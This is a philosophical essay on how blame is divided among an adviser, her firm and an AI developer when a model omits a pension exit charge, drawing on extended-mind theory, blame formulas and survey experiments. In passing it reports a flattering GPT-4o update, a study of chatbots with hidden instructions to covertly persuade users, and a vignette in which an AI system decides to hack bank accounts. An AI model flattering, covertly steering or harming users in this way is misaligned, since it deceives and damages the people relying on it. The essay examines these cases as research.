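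Clark and Chalmers remark that interfering with someone's surroundings, such as Otto's notebook, can be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, the more closely a model is integrated with its user, the more careful its developer should be about changing it. In *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, Vold and Hernández-Orallo imagine Helen, an 80-year-old with Alzheimer's disease whose glasses label objects and recognise her relatives. They argue that because such a device becomes part of the patient's mind, its manufacturer needs her informed consent to update it, discontinue it or look at its data. Under a strict interpretation, they say, modifying the device is comparable to modifying her brain.

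In *The ethics of extension*, Stronge (2026) quotes Chalmers's later remark that if a smartphone is part of its owner, stealing it is more like assault than theft. Stronge criticizes Clark and Chalmers for overlooking the companies that determine what the phone does, and asks what it means to pay monthly rent for part of one's mind and to find advertisements in it.

The interference argument supports the case against the developer less than one might expect in the accepted version. If the model had always left out exit charges, the developer supplied an incomplete reasoning aid but didn't interfere with anything. If the model used to list the charges and a silent update stopped it, the developer did something more like tearing a page out of Otto's notebook. The client loses £12,000 in both cases. Interfering with the adviser's mind would also primarily wrong the adviser, but the client lost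 the money. His complaint doesn't depend on any theory about where her mind ends, because it is that the developer supplied a model that advisers would foreseeably rely on and could have found the gap.

It would also be odd if the developer's duties simply rose with integration. The adviser who pasted in the answer is less integrated with her model on most of Heersmink's dimensions than the one who argued with it for forty turns. The developer would then owe her less care, even though she had less protection against the model's mistakes. How much people foreseeably rely on a model seems a better guide to how carefully the developer should test it. Integration matters more when the developer changes the model, because a user who has spent a year adapting to it has more to lose from an unannounced update.

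### Support that serves someone else

In the cases so far, the developer has been careless at worst, but it could also build a model to serve someone other than the user. Philosophers use "scaffolding" for things outside a person that change the mental demands of a task, whether or not they count as part of her mind. A month planner, for example, lets her find two free days at a glance. Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, call scaffolding hostile when it changes the task in ways that undermine the interests of the person attempting it and serve someone else's. A confusing calendar isn't hostile if nobody benefits from the confusion.

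Their main example is the slot machine. On a fair mechanical machine, a player who watched the reels for long enough could learn something about the odds, and a near miss meant the reels had almost stopped on a win. On later machines, a random number generator picks the result and the reels only display it. Designers can match most of the generator's numbers to losing positions, so the odds are much worse than the reels suggest and near misses appear more often. A 1984 patent for this method said it was important that players perceive a greater chance of a payoff than the machine actually gives. The player reads the reels just as she would on a fair machine, but this leads her to keep playing and lose more money.

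Timms and Spurrett call scaffolding "deep" when a significant part of the computation takes place outside the person, as with a slide rule, and "shallow" when it is little more than a cue, such as a sign on a door. A model that compares two pensions is deep scaffolding, so a developer that wanted to exploit its users would have many opportunities to do so.

Gamblers play voluntarily, but Timms and Spurrett don't think this makes the machines less hostile. Someone who goes to a casino willing to lose a little money for fun has to keep deciding whether to stop, and the machine works against her on that decision. Likewise, an adviser who chooses to use a model hasn't chosen to let it favour one pension provider.

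The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that anyone can easily exploit people through shared resources. Changing the maps in a train station would be an expensive way to mislead one passenger, and whoever did it would probably gain nothing. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino profits from whoever comes in, so it doesn't need to single out a victim, and it can track each player. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned to predict how much each player could lose before quitting and to send someone over with vouchers just before the player reached that amount. Phones now give other companies similar opportunities. A chat model is more like the casino than the train map, since it can answer each person differently and users rarely see one another's answers.

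If a pension provider had paid the developer to make its transfers look cheap, and the model left out the exit charge for that reason, the model would be hostile scaffolding. The original case is less clear. The client's old provider benefited from the omission because it collected the charge, but it had no influence over the model, and it would be strange to call the model hostile just because somebody gained. To assign blame, we need to know whether anyone shaped the model for their own benefit, or noticed that they were benefiting and left it alone. The flattering GPT-4o update doesn't clearly qualify as hostile either. Flattery might bring users back, but OpenAI says it didn't intend this behaviour, and it began removing the update within days.

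### Covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well a developer could secretly steer its users. They built a chatbot service like the commercial ones, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

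Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers counted answers about a payment of $1,500 a month as votes for or against it, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from no effect.

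Part of the explanation is that the covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to present its arguments about basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. But the views of people who did receive the arguments shifted by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely than people with an ordinary chatbot to say that theirs was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they trusted it about as much.

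These results are fairly reassuring about political opinions, but less so about the adviser. She brings up pension transfers herself, so a slanted model would have a chance to influence her every time. Velez and colleagues separately paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present either a positive or a balanced view of it. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert arguments about basic income, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Velez and colleagues consider this test closer to open persuasion because they had directed people to the topic. An adviser's questions also direct the model to a topic. The model could also hide a charge from her without arguing for anything, by leaving the charge out.

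The small effect is also better evidence about harm than about fault. A developer that secretly instructs a model to influence users' opinions wrongs them even if few change their minds. Velez and colleagues tested only hidden instructions, whereas a developer could also train a model to be more persuasive. But they point out that outside auditors could catch such a scheme by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions had changed. Auditors could look for missing charges in the same way, if they knew which charges to expect.

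### The nearest human

When something goes wrong, the user's actions are usually easier to see than the developer's. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied how this affects blame in accidents involving complex automated systems, such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

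The adviser is an obvious candidate for responsibility because her name is on the recommendation. The developer could argue that she also chose to use the model, wrote the prompt and profited from the time it saved her. Each of these points has some force, but her firm may have made the choice for her, and the developer could have changed the model's default of mentioning exit charges only when asked. The developer also profits from her use of the model.

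The adviser may also benefit less than it seems. Klenk describes an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who rely on AI to produce something risk blame if it goes badly, without earning matching praise if it goes well. Vold and Hernández-Orallo disagree about the praise, at least when the AI system is part of the user's mind. They imagine a boy with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who uses a device that helps him focus, and they would give him full credit for what he learns with it. But even if the adviser deserves little praise for a good comparison, she still keeps her fee.

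The developer's reply is a reason to hold the adviser responsible for what she did, but not to hold only her responsible. In the accepted version she was careless, which makes her a convenient crumple zone, because an investigator who has found one careless person may not ask why the model leaves out charges. In the worked-through version, blaming her alone would be closer to the mistake Elish describes. Whether or not a court would treat the omission as a product defect, the developer should be able to tell the client what it tested for and what it knew.

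### Taking a model away

A developer can also disrupt people's reasoning by withdrawing a model. Bye and Kuhlmann report that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users and provoked a significant backlash. They complain that critics treated the users' objections as evidence of unhealthy dependence instead of asking what the users had lost. They argue that anyone who systematically disrupts an active "reasoning environment" owes a justification in proportion to what is being cut off. They apply this even to a system that only supports a person's thinking, so their argument doesn't depend on the extended view.

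Their standard suits the case of the flattering update better than the consent rule that Vold and Hernández-Orallo propose. OpenAI released the update and later removed it, both times without asking its users. Both decisions would be wrong under a strict consent rule, and users who enjoyed the flattery might have refused the removal. If OpenAI instead needed a proportionate justification, the removal is easy to defend, because the model was urging people to act on impulse and they had been using it for only a few days. The release is harder to defend, given the testers' doubts.

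Bye and Kuhlmann also argue that users are often uniquely placed to provide evidence about whether a model extends their thinking or has made them dependent on it. The adviser knows things about her own work that the developer doesn't. But the people who tried the flattering update before its release liked it, so a user's opinion of a model isn't enough to establish whether it is good for her.

A developer can't reasonably keep every old model running forever, but it can plan for what happens when one stops. Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out that the danger arises when a person is left without the extender. They recommend that certifiers examine what happens when an extender changes or stops working, as well as how it performs in use. Suppose the adviser's model did list exit charges, she stopped looking for them herself, and the developer withdrew the model overnight. If she missed a charge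 the following Monday, she and her firm should have had another way to catch it. But the developer could have foreseen that advisers would lose the habit, and a few months' notice would have given her time to relearn it.

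## How blame can be divided among several parties

The adviser, her firm and the developer could each have prevented the client's loss. The adviser could have phoned the old provider, the firm could have instructed the model to list every charge, and the developer could have warned its customers that the model often misses fees. If all three were at fault, asking how much of the blame each should take assumes that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide, an assumption some philosophers reject.

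### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard, even in principle, to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued that individual officials can still be responsible for what they contributed, and that we shouldn't blame only the person at the top or only the government as a whole. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in 1996, since large teams write most software and often build on components that other people wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that people also share tasks with the technology itself, and each affects the other, so it can be difficult to link one person's action directly to another's injury.

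The developer in the pension case is also made up of many people. One team might have chosen training signals that favoured short comparisons, another might have written tests that didn't cover exit charges, and a manager might have set a release date that left no time for more tests. Part of the difficulty is finding out who did what, and good records would help with that. But even if we knew exactly what had happened, we might still not know whom to blame, because everyone might have done a competent job and the gap might have arisen only from the way their work fitted together.

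### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that talk of "sharing" responsibility is misleading because it suggests a fixed amount to be divided among everyone involved. He denied that anyone becomes less responsible just because other people are responsible too. An action leads to harm only in combination with other conditions. The adviser's failure to check cost the client money only because his old provider had an exit charge and he had savings to lose. Nobody thinks these conditions make her less responsible, and Zimmerman saw no reason to treat another person's wrongdoing differently.

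We could object that the exit charge was only part of the background, whereas the developer's failure to warn her was another cause of the loss, so she supplied only part of what caused it. Even if that is right, she is less responsible because she contributed less, not because the developer was guilty. Suppose the developer had sent a warning but a power cut had stopped it from reaching her. She would have contributed exactly as much to the loss as if the developer had carelessly sent nothing, but nobody else could take the rest of the blame.

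Compensation is divided like a pie, which may make it seem natural to picture blame the same way, but one party's blame can grow without reducing another's. The client lost £12,000, so if the firm pays him £8,000, only £4,000 is left for anyone else to pay. But if he learns that the developer knew about the gap, he can become angry with the developer and stay just as angry with an adviser who never read her own recommendation. He might also learn something that gives him a reason to excuse her, for example that the developer had assured her that the model listed every charge. The reason would be that she had better grounds for trusting the model, not that the developer was also to blame.

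We can say that the developer is more blameworthy than the adviser without dividing blame between them, just as we can say that one person is taller than another. It is harder to say how much more. Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, complained that philosophers, even Fischer and Ravizza, had done too little work on partial responsibility for outcomes. Mellema (1988), in *Individuals, Groups, and Shared Moral Responsibility*, had earlier tried to separate the factors that affect how responsible each member of a group is from those that people wrongly think do.

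### Small acts that add up

Harm can result even when nobody does anything noticeably wrong. In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, Floridi (2012) uses "distributed morality" for cases in which acts that are neutral or negligible on their own combine into something morally good or bad. He thinks most acts fall below a threshold of moral significance, sometimes because other people's care limits their effects, as when a speeding driver avoids an accident because other drivers are careful. Enough small acts together can cross the threshold. His examples are mostly of good outcomes. Between 1994 and 2007, credit cards from Britain's Co-operative Bank raised £3 million for Oxfam, although a customer who spent £100 added only 25p.

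The thumbs-up ratings used in the flattering GPT-4o update are close to an example of harm caused only by many people's actions combined. No single rating hurt anyone, but together they may have helped push the model towards flattery. The example is imperfect because OpenAI could see the ratings as a whole and decided how much weight to give them.

Floridi compares his idea to distributed knowledge. One person knows only that either the car is in the garage or Jill took it, and another knows only that it isn't in the garage. Together, they know enough to conclude that Jill took it. Heersmink objects that the credit card donations are different. The total is exactly the sum of the individual donations, and no central controller is using the customers, bank staff and software to carry out an intention, so it is hard to see them as a joint agent. A better parallel to the car example is a couple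 trying to remember the name of a show they saw on their honeymoon more than 40 years earlier. One recalls that John Hanson was in it, and the other then remembers the title, "Desert Song".

In the worked-through version of the pension case, some of what the adviser and the model produced over forty turns may have been like the couple's answer. The missing charge was different, since we can describe the model's omission and the adviser's failure to notice it without supposing that the two formed a joint agent.

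### Full responsibility by default

Heersmink's objection is weaker against Floridi's later proposal, which doesn't need a joint agent. In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), Floridi suggests that when neutral acts add up to a harm, we should by default hold everyone who helped to cause it fully responsible, whatever they intended. He takes the idea partly from the training of neural networks, in which a program works backwards from an error in the output and adjusts the connections that produced it. We would identify the harm, find the network of people and systems that caused it, assign full responsibility to each of them, correct what went wrong, and repeat this until the results were acceptable. We would release from responsibility anyone who could show that they had not been involved.

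Floridi illustrates the default and its exceptions with two Dutch court cases. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that when a third cyclist joins a pair, each of the three is entirely responsible, because any of them can easily correct the situation. An earlier case, from 1931, concerned a river where up to three boats could moor next to one another. When a fourth boat joined them, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have had much more difficulty correcting the situation.

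The rulings suggest asking who could easily have prevented the loss. The adviser could have made a phone call and the developer could have added a warning, so they are like the cyclists. The client may never have heard of exit charges, so he is like someone on one of the first three boats.

A rule that holds people fully responsible for a harm they neither intended nor carelessly caused seems unfair. Floridi accepts that it sometimes is, and calls those cases tragic. In other cases, he defends the rule by saying that people would know about it in advance and could restrain themselves and one another, and that its purpose would be to prevent harm, not to punish anyone. This makes his "full responsibility" sound more like answerability than blameworthiness. Even if a careful adviser knew the rule when she started using the model, her client would be mistaken to resent her as he would a careless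 one.

Floridi also admits that the rule may put more pressure on cautious people than on reckless ones. Careful advisers might stop using models altogether, while careless ones kept using them and relied on other people's checks. He would deal with this partly by still holding individuals responsible for their own recklessness. The adviser who pasted in the answer without reading it would be at fault for that and would also share the default responsibility.

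### Ability, supervision and role

Strasser (2021), in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, questions whether the number of people involved determines each one's share of responsibility. She considers two other grounds for giving one party a larger share. One is a greater ability to foresee and influence the outcome. The other is an established social relationship, such as that between parent and child or employer and employee. Both usually apply to the same party, since adults tend to foresee more than children do. If a child understands a situation better than the adult, Strasser thinks it reasonable to give the relationship more weight than ability.

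The two grounds can conflict when a person works with an AI system. A model that could search fee schedules far faster than the adviser would be more responsible on grounds of ability, but the adviser is the professional the client hired. Strasser asks whether such systems could sometimes deserve the larger share of blame. She assumes for the sake of argument that some are minimal moral agents, but the model in the pension case probably can't bear blame at all. Its ability to search fee schedules still matters, because the developer has less excuse for selling a model that doesn't search them.

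Strasser also points out that when we hold one party less responsible, it isn't clear who should bear the responsibility left over. If Zimmerman is right, there may be nothing left over. The adviser isn't more blameworthy just because the model can't share the blame, any more than she would be if a power cut had caused the omission.

Cañas (2022) argues in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* that two people who collaborate share responsibility for the consequences because each supervises what the other is doing. Without this mutual supervision, he argues, neither is co-responsible for what the other does. He would apply the same principle to a person and an AI system, taking into account how badly people monitor machines.

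This has an awkward result when applied to the accepted version. The adviser in that version didn't supervise the model at all, so she would not be co-responsible for its omission, whereas the adviser who questioned it for forty turns might be. Cañas could reply that someone who ought to have supervised is responsible for not doing so. That seems right, but then the adviser's responsibility comes from her duty to supervise and not from any supervision.

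Some writers focus more on what people should do next than on past blame. Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2025), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, treat responsibility as a social role that people and AI systems can share, and value it for encouraging good behaviour in future. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that everyone shares a responsibility to help identify and discuss the problems AI creates. She draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who observed that people escape individual liability by pleading ignorance, hiding behind their employers or pointing out how little power they have. All three excuses are available in the pension case. The developer, firm and adviser can agree on who will check for exit charges from now on without first agreeing on who was at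 fault for the last one. But the client has already lost his money and could reasonably want to know who was at fault.

### A measure of responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to quantify how blame is divided. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the common idea that one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This test fails when there is more than enough to bring about the result. In an 11–0 election, no single vote changed the outcome, but it would be odd to conclude that no vote helped cause the victory. So they also count something as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had certain other things been different, with further conditions to rule out false positives.

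They define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on what that party did. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority would score 1. Anyone who wasn't a cause scores 0.

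In the pension case, suppose that the model left out the exit charge, the adviser didn't check, and the developer gave no warning that its model often misses charges. Suppose also that a warning would have made the adviser check and that a check would have revealed the charge. The client would have kept his money if any one of these three things had been different. No other changes are needed, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. The scores add up to 3, which makes sense only if responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among the parties.

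Suppose instead that the old provider will waive the charge if it receives three forms by Friday. The model leaves one form out of the package it prepares, the adviser forgets to send another, and the developer's filing program deletes the third. Any one of these errors alone would have cost the client £12,000. The loss would depend on the adviser's form only if the other two had arrived, so *k* is 2 and she scores 1/3. So do the model's error and the developer's. These scores add up to 1, but that isn't a general rule, since the eleven voters' scores add up to nearly 2.

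The adviser's score therefore falls from 1 to 1/3 because other people's forms also went missing, although she was just as forgetful either way. If the filing program had deleted two forms, she would score only 1/4. Zimmerman rejects this kind of reduction. One could even argue for the opposite ranking, since an error that would have cost the client his money by itself seems at least as serious as one that did so only in combination with two others. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. That name fits the results better, because the two other missing forms plausibly made hers less critical, but it is much less plausible that they made her less to blame for forgetting it.

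They also notice that the measure treats large and small contributions alike. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. They say that each person scores 1/2, but by their own definition each should score 1, since the porch would have held without either load. They propose weighting the contributions, which works as they intend if either load alone would have brought down the porch. The scores then become 0.9 and 0.1. It is less clear what to weigh in the pension case, because a missing warning and a missed phone call have no physical weight.

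A careless person can also score 0. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's throw was just as accurate and would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown, but he scores 0 because his rock hit nothing. Likewise, a second adviser at the firm would score 0 if he had prepared the same unread recommendation and was about to send it when the first adviser's went out. He might still deserve criticism for doing his job badly. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) point out in *Attributing Responsibility* that people sometimes hold individuals responsible even though their contribution made no relevant difference.

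### From responsibility to blame

The degree of responsibility depends on what happened, not on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a party could expect to have, given what they believed before they acted. To calculate it, we list the situations the party thought possible, work out their degree of responsibility in each, multiply it by the probability they gave that situation, and add up the results. Suppose that in a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and each marksman thinks his own is as likely as any other to be the live one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

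In the pension case, suppose the adviser expected the model to leave out a costly charge in 2% of comparisons, while the developer's tests had shown a rate of 10%. If the model leaves out a charge and the adviser doesn't check, her degree of responsibility for the loss is 1. If it leaves nothing out, there is no loss and her degree of responsibility is 0. Her degree of blame for not checking is therefore 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0, or 0.02. The developer's degree of blame for giving no warning depends both on the 10% rate and on what it expected advisers to do without a warning.

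| What the party believed | Calculation | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser: the model misses 2% of charges | 0.02 × 1 | 0.02 |
| Developer: it misses 10%, and advisers won't check unless warned | 0.10 × 1 | 0.10 |
| Developer: it misses 10%, but half of advisers will check anyway | 0.10 × 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Developer that ran no tests and assumed 1%: advisers won't check unless warned | 0.01 × 1 | 0.01 |

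In the first two rows, the developer's degree of blame, 0.10, is five times the adviser's, 0.02. These degrees are not shares of a total, so they need not add up to 1. The adviser's decision was not almost innocent, because if she handles 50 transfers a year and never checks any, she should expect about one client a year to lose money. A developer that expects 1,000 unchecked comparisons should expect about 100 losses from a single decision not to warn.

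In the last row, the developer has the lowest degree of blame because it didn't test its model. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar problem, in which a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what he actually believed, but much higher given what he would have believed after reading the medical literature and taking the patient's blood pressure. We can judge the developer the same way. If proper tests would have shown a 10% rate, its degree of blame rises from 0.01 to 0.10. If the developer had published that figure and the adviser should have read it, hers rises to 0.10 as well. But we have to decide what each of them should have known before we can use the formula, and that was already the hard part of the knowledge condition.

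The formula also leaves out people's duties. The client could have kept his money by phoning his old provider himself. If he too expected an error in 2% of cases, his degree of blame is the same as the adviser's, although he was paying her to find such things out. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. They accept that we need both for a moral verdict, and give the example of President Truman's decision to drop atomic bombs on Japan, which we can't judge without asking what else he could have done. In the pension case, a developer that could have prevented the loss with a one-sentence warning seems more blameworthy than one that could have prevented it only by withdrawing a model that helped most clients, but the formula could give both the same degree of blame.

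Some causes that score highly are not candidates for blame. The exit charge has a degree of responsibility of 1, since the client would have lost nothing without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers a refined definition of causation that accounts for what is normal or typical, which might let us treat an ordinary fee as background. It wouldn't exclude the model's omission, which also scores 1. We could calculate a degree of blame for the model by substituting its stated confidence for belief. If it reported 99% confidence that its comparison was complete, its degree of blame would be 0.01. But we could do the same calculation for any program that displays a percentage, whether or not it can deserve blame.

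## How people assign credit and blame in experiments

Heersmink and Keshet would not blame a model for leaving out the exit charge, but in experiments on similar cases, many people do blame AI systems. Most of these experiments use vignettes, short written stories that differ between groups in only a few details. Participants rate how much responsibility, credit or blame each party deserves, and the researchers check whether the details changed the ratings.

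The ratings are opinions, and most people could be wrong about who deserves blame. But the adviser's client, her employer and perhaps a jury will form opinions like these about her. Philosophers also appeal to what people would say about cases like the forgetful babysitter. Experiments can test whether people do say it, and whether irrelevant details affect their judgments.

### Blaming a tool

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI assistant. The scenarios varied in whether the assistant spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate, whether it was active, and whether the car crashed. Participants rated, from −100 to 100, how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible.

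It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. After a crash, an active assistant scored 47 points higher than an inactive one, and its driver scored 28 points lower. When there was no crash, the active assistant scored 137 points higher and the driver 43 points lower. So people gave the assistant much more credit for a good outcome than blame for a bad one. They also said it was a tool, whatever the outcome.

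Ratings of blame and praise followed the same pattern, so people probably weren't using "responsible" to mean only "helped to cause it", which would have made these answers consistent. Longin and colleagues then gave 194 people the crash story with a warning system that didn't use AI, and found no reliable sign that responsibility moved from the driver to the system. They conclude that people share out responsibility only when AI is involved. The evidence for "only" is weak, because the driver's average rating still fell by 17 points when the ordinary system was active, compared with 28 for the AI assistant. They also didn't test the ordinary system in a story with a good outcome, so people might praise any device that prevents a crash.

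In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied legal fault by having 199 Americans act as jurors in cases such as one where an AI system deleted a business's data. Each participant judged two cases, dividing 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. About 36% gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. People who thought AI systems could plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame them. Participants blamed the system more often in the two cases where the company had also contributed to the harm. One participant wrote that the system could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it, so some of the blame for the system may have been blame for the company.

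Nguyen and colleagues next told participants that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant had given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. This participant then raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%. The company would have had 55% if it had taken on its system's share. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user. Many of these participants had only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, but in 26 judgments the victim or user gained more than proportional scaling would have given them.

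Because the shares had to add up to 100%, removing one party was bound to raise someone else's share. So we can't tell from the experiment whether participants thought the user had become more blameworthy, an idea Zimmerman would say makes no sense. The results do suggest that if a jury had to divide the client's £12,000 loss, some of the model's share could go to the adviser, or even to the client.

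### Less credit, but no less blame

In 2023, Porsdam Mann and colleagues described a credit–blame asymmetry, in which people who use AI risk blame for bad results without earning equal praise for good ones. They reasoned that credit depends on effort and skill, which a model makes less necessary, whereas someone can be just as careless with a model as without one.

In the summer of 2023, some of the same researchers ran the experiment reported in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024). They told 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. In different versions of the story, Robin had written the post without AI, with a standard language model, or with a personalised model further trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful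 information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

Using the standard model lowered Robin's credit by 19 points in the United Kingdom, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. (A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore.) It didn't reliably reduce blame anywhere, and in the United Kingdom it increased blame by 11 points. Longin and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their driver lost more responsibility for avoiding a crash than for having one. *The Bot Made Me Do It* also reports that 341 business students marked a colleague down more for poor work when the colleague had used AI, because they held the colleague more responsible for it.

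The asymmetry seems fair in Robin's case, since Robin put in little effort and barely checked the post. The adviser who pasted in the model's answer is in a similar position. But no version of the story had Robin carefully question the model for forty turns. The reasoning behind the asymmetry suggests that a user who did this should get more credit for a good result and less blame for a bad one, but the experiment didn't test whether people would agree.

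Personalisation restored most of the lost credit. In the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore, Robin got 14 to 18 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one. This was not reliably less than Robin got for writing without AI. In China the gain was only 5 points, which could have been chance. Fitting an artefact to its user is one of Heersmink's eight dimensions of integration, so the restored credit might be a sign that people saw the personalised model as part of Robin.

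If they had, the disinformation should also have seemed more like Robin's own, and blame should have risen. Blame rose only in China, by 5 points, and that difference was no longer reliable once Earp and colleagues controlled for participants' attitudes to technology and experience with language models. Perhaps Robin's carelessness had already attracted so much blame that personalisation could add little. But several participants said that the post drew on work Robin had already done, which suggests a simpler explanation for the extra credit. We would also credit a columnist if an assistant compiled a book from her old columns, without thinking that the assistant was part of her mind. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test a model that had learned Robin's preferences from years of clicks. It would fit Robin just as closely but contain hardly any of Robin's work.

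### Doctors who follow AI advice and doctors who don't

The adviser might defend herself by saying that she followed the model's recommendation. Researchers have tested how well this defence works for doctors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a story in which an AI system recommends a treatment, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient comes to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. In their story, a woman with ovarian cancer gets worse after a doctor gives her either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could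 have made the same decision. These are the US averages, arranged by what the doctor did.

| | Doctor gave the standard dose | Doctor gave the non-standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| AI system had recommended that dose | 5.45 | 5.16 |
| AI system had recommended the other dose | 5.03 | 4.74 |

On a seven-point scale, the AI system's agreement with the doctor added 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.29. Both effects are small, but a recommendation from the hospital's AI system seems to have counted for at least as much as ordinary medical practice. German doctors rated a colleague who accepted the system's advice about equally well whichever dose it had recommended.

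If an AI system is usually reliable, it may be right to think better of a doctor whose judgment matched the system's, though people may overestimate how reliable it is. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In a case of missed bleeding in the brain, 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, 50% did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% did when the system had found it. The version in which both missed the bleeding is closest to the pension case, and it suggests that people blame someone only slightly less when an AI system made the same mistake.

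That protection grew when the researchers told participants how often the AI system wrongly cleared a scan, and the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. Participants may have taken the error rate as a sign that such bleeding is easy to miss, even though knowing the error rate gives a user more reason to check. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suspects that people tend to think of AI as magic.

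Gonzalez, Amo and Smith found in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* that people who believed automation works perfectly blamed a human analyst less for a failure and the AI system more. The same belief could make people too hard on a doctor who disagrees with an AI system and too easy on an adviser who relies on one. If so, these people's judgments rest partly on a mistake about how well AI systems work, and are weaker evidence of who deserves blame.

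People do seem to care how a professional reached a decision. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment with 282 participants, in which an AI system correctly flagged a scan but the radiologist missed the bleeding. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the system had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also looked at it beforehand. The extra look didn't help the patient, so participants were apparently giving credit for trying to judge the scan independently. They might likewise be more lenient towards an adviser who had compared the two transfers herself before she opened the model.

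### When the AI system decides

The doctors and the adviser with a chat window all made the final decision themselves. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how people assign blame as an AI system makes more of the decisions. About 160 people read a story in which a system hacks into bank accounts. In one version, the user tells it to make money by hacking. In another, the user only tells it to make money, and it chooses to hack. In the third, the system itself chooses both the goal of getting money and the method. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

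| Who chose what | User's blame | AI system's blame |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, system chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| System chose both | 49 | 73 |

Blame depended mainly on whether the user had chosen the harmful method. Letting the system choose the goal as well as the method made almost no difference. The adviser in the delegated version of the pension case is most like the user in the second row, but people might blame her more than they blamed him because she got the transfer she asked for, while he never asked for a crime.

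In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI system told a person to make money and the person chose to hack. Participants rated the person's blame at about 94 and the system's at about 25. People therefore blamed a human more than an AI system for making the same choice.

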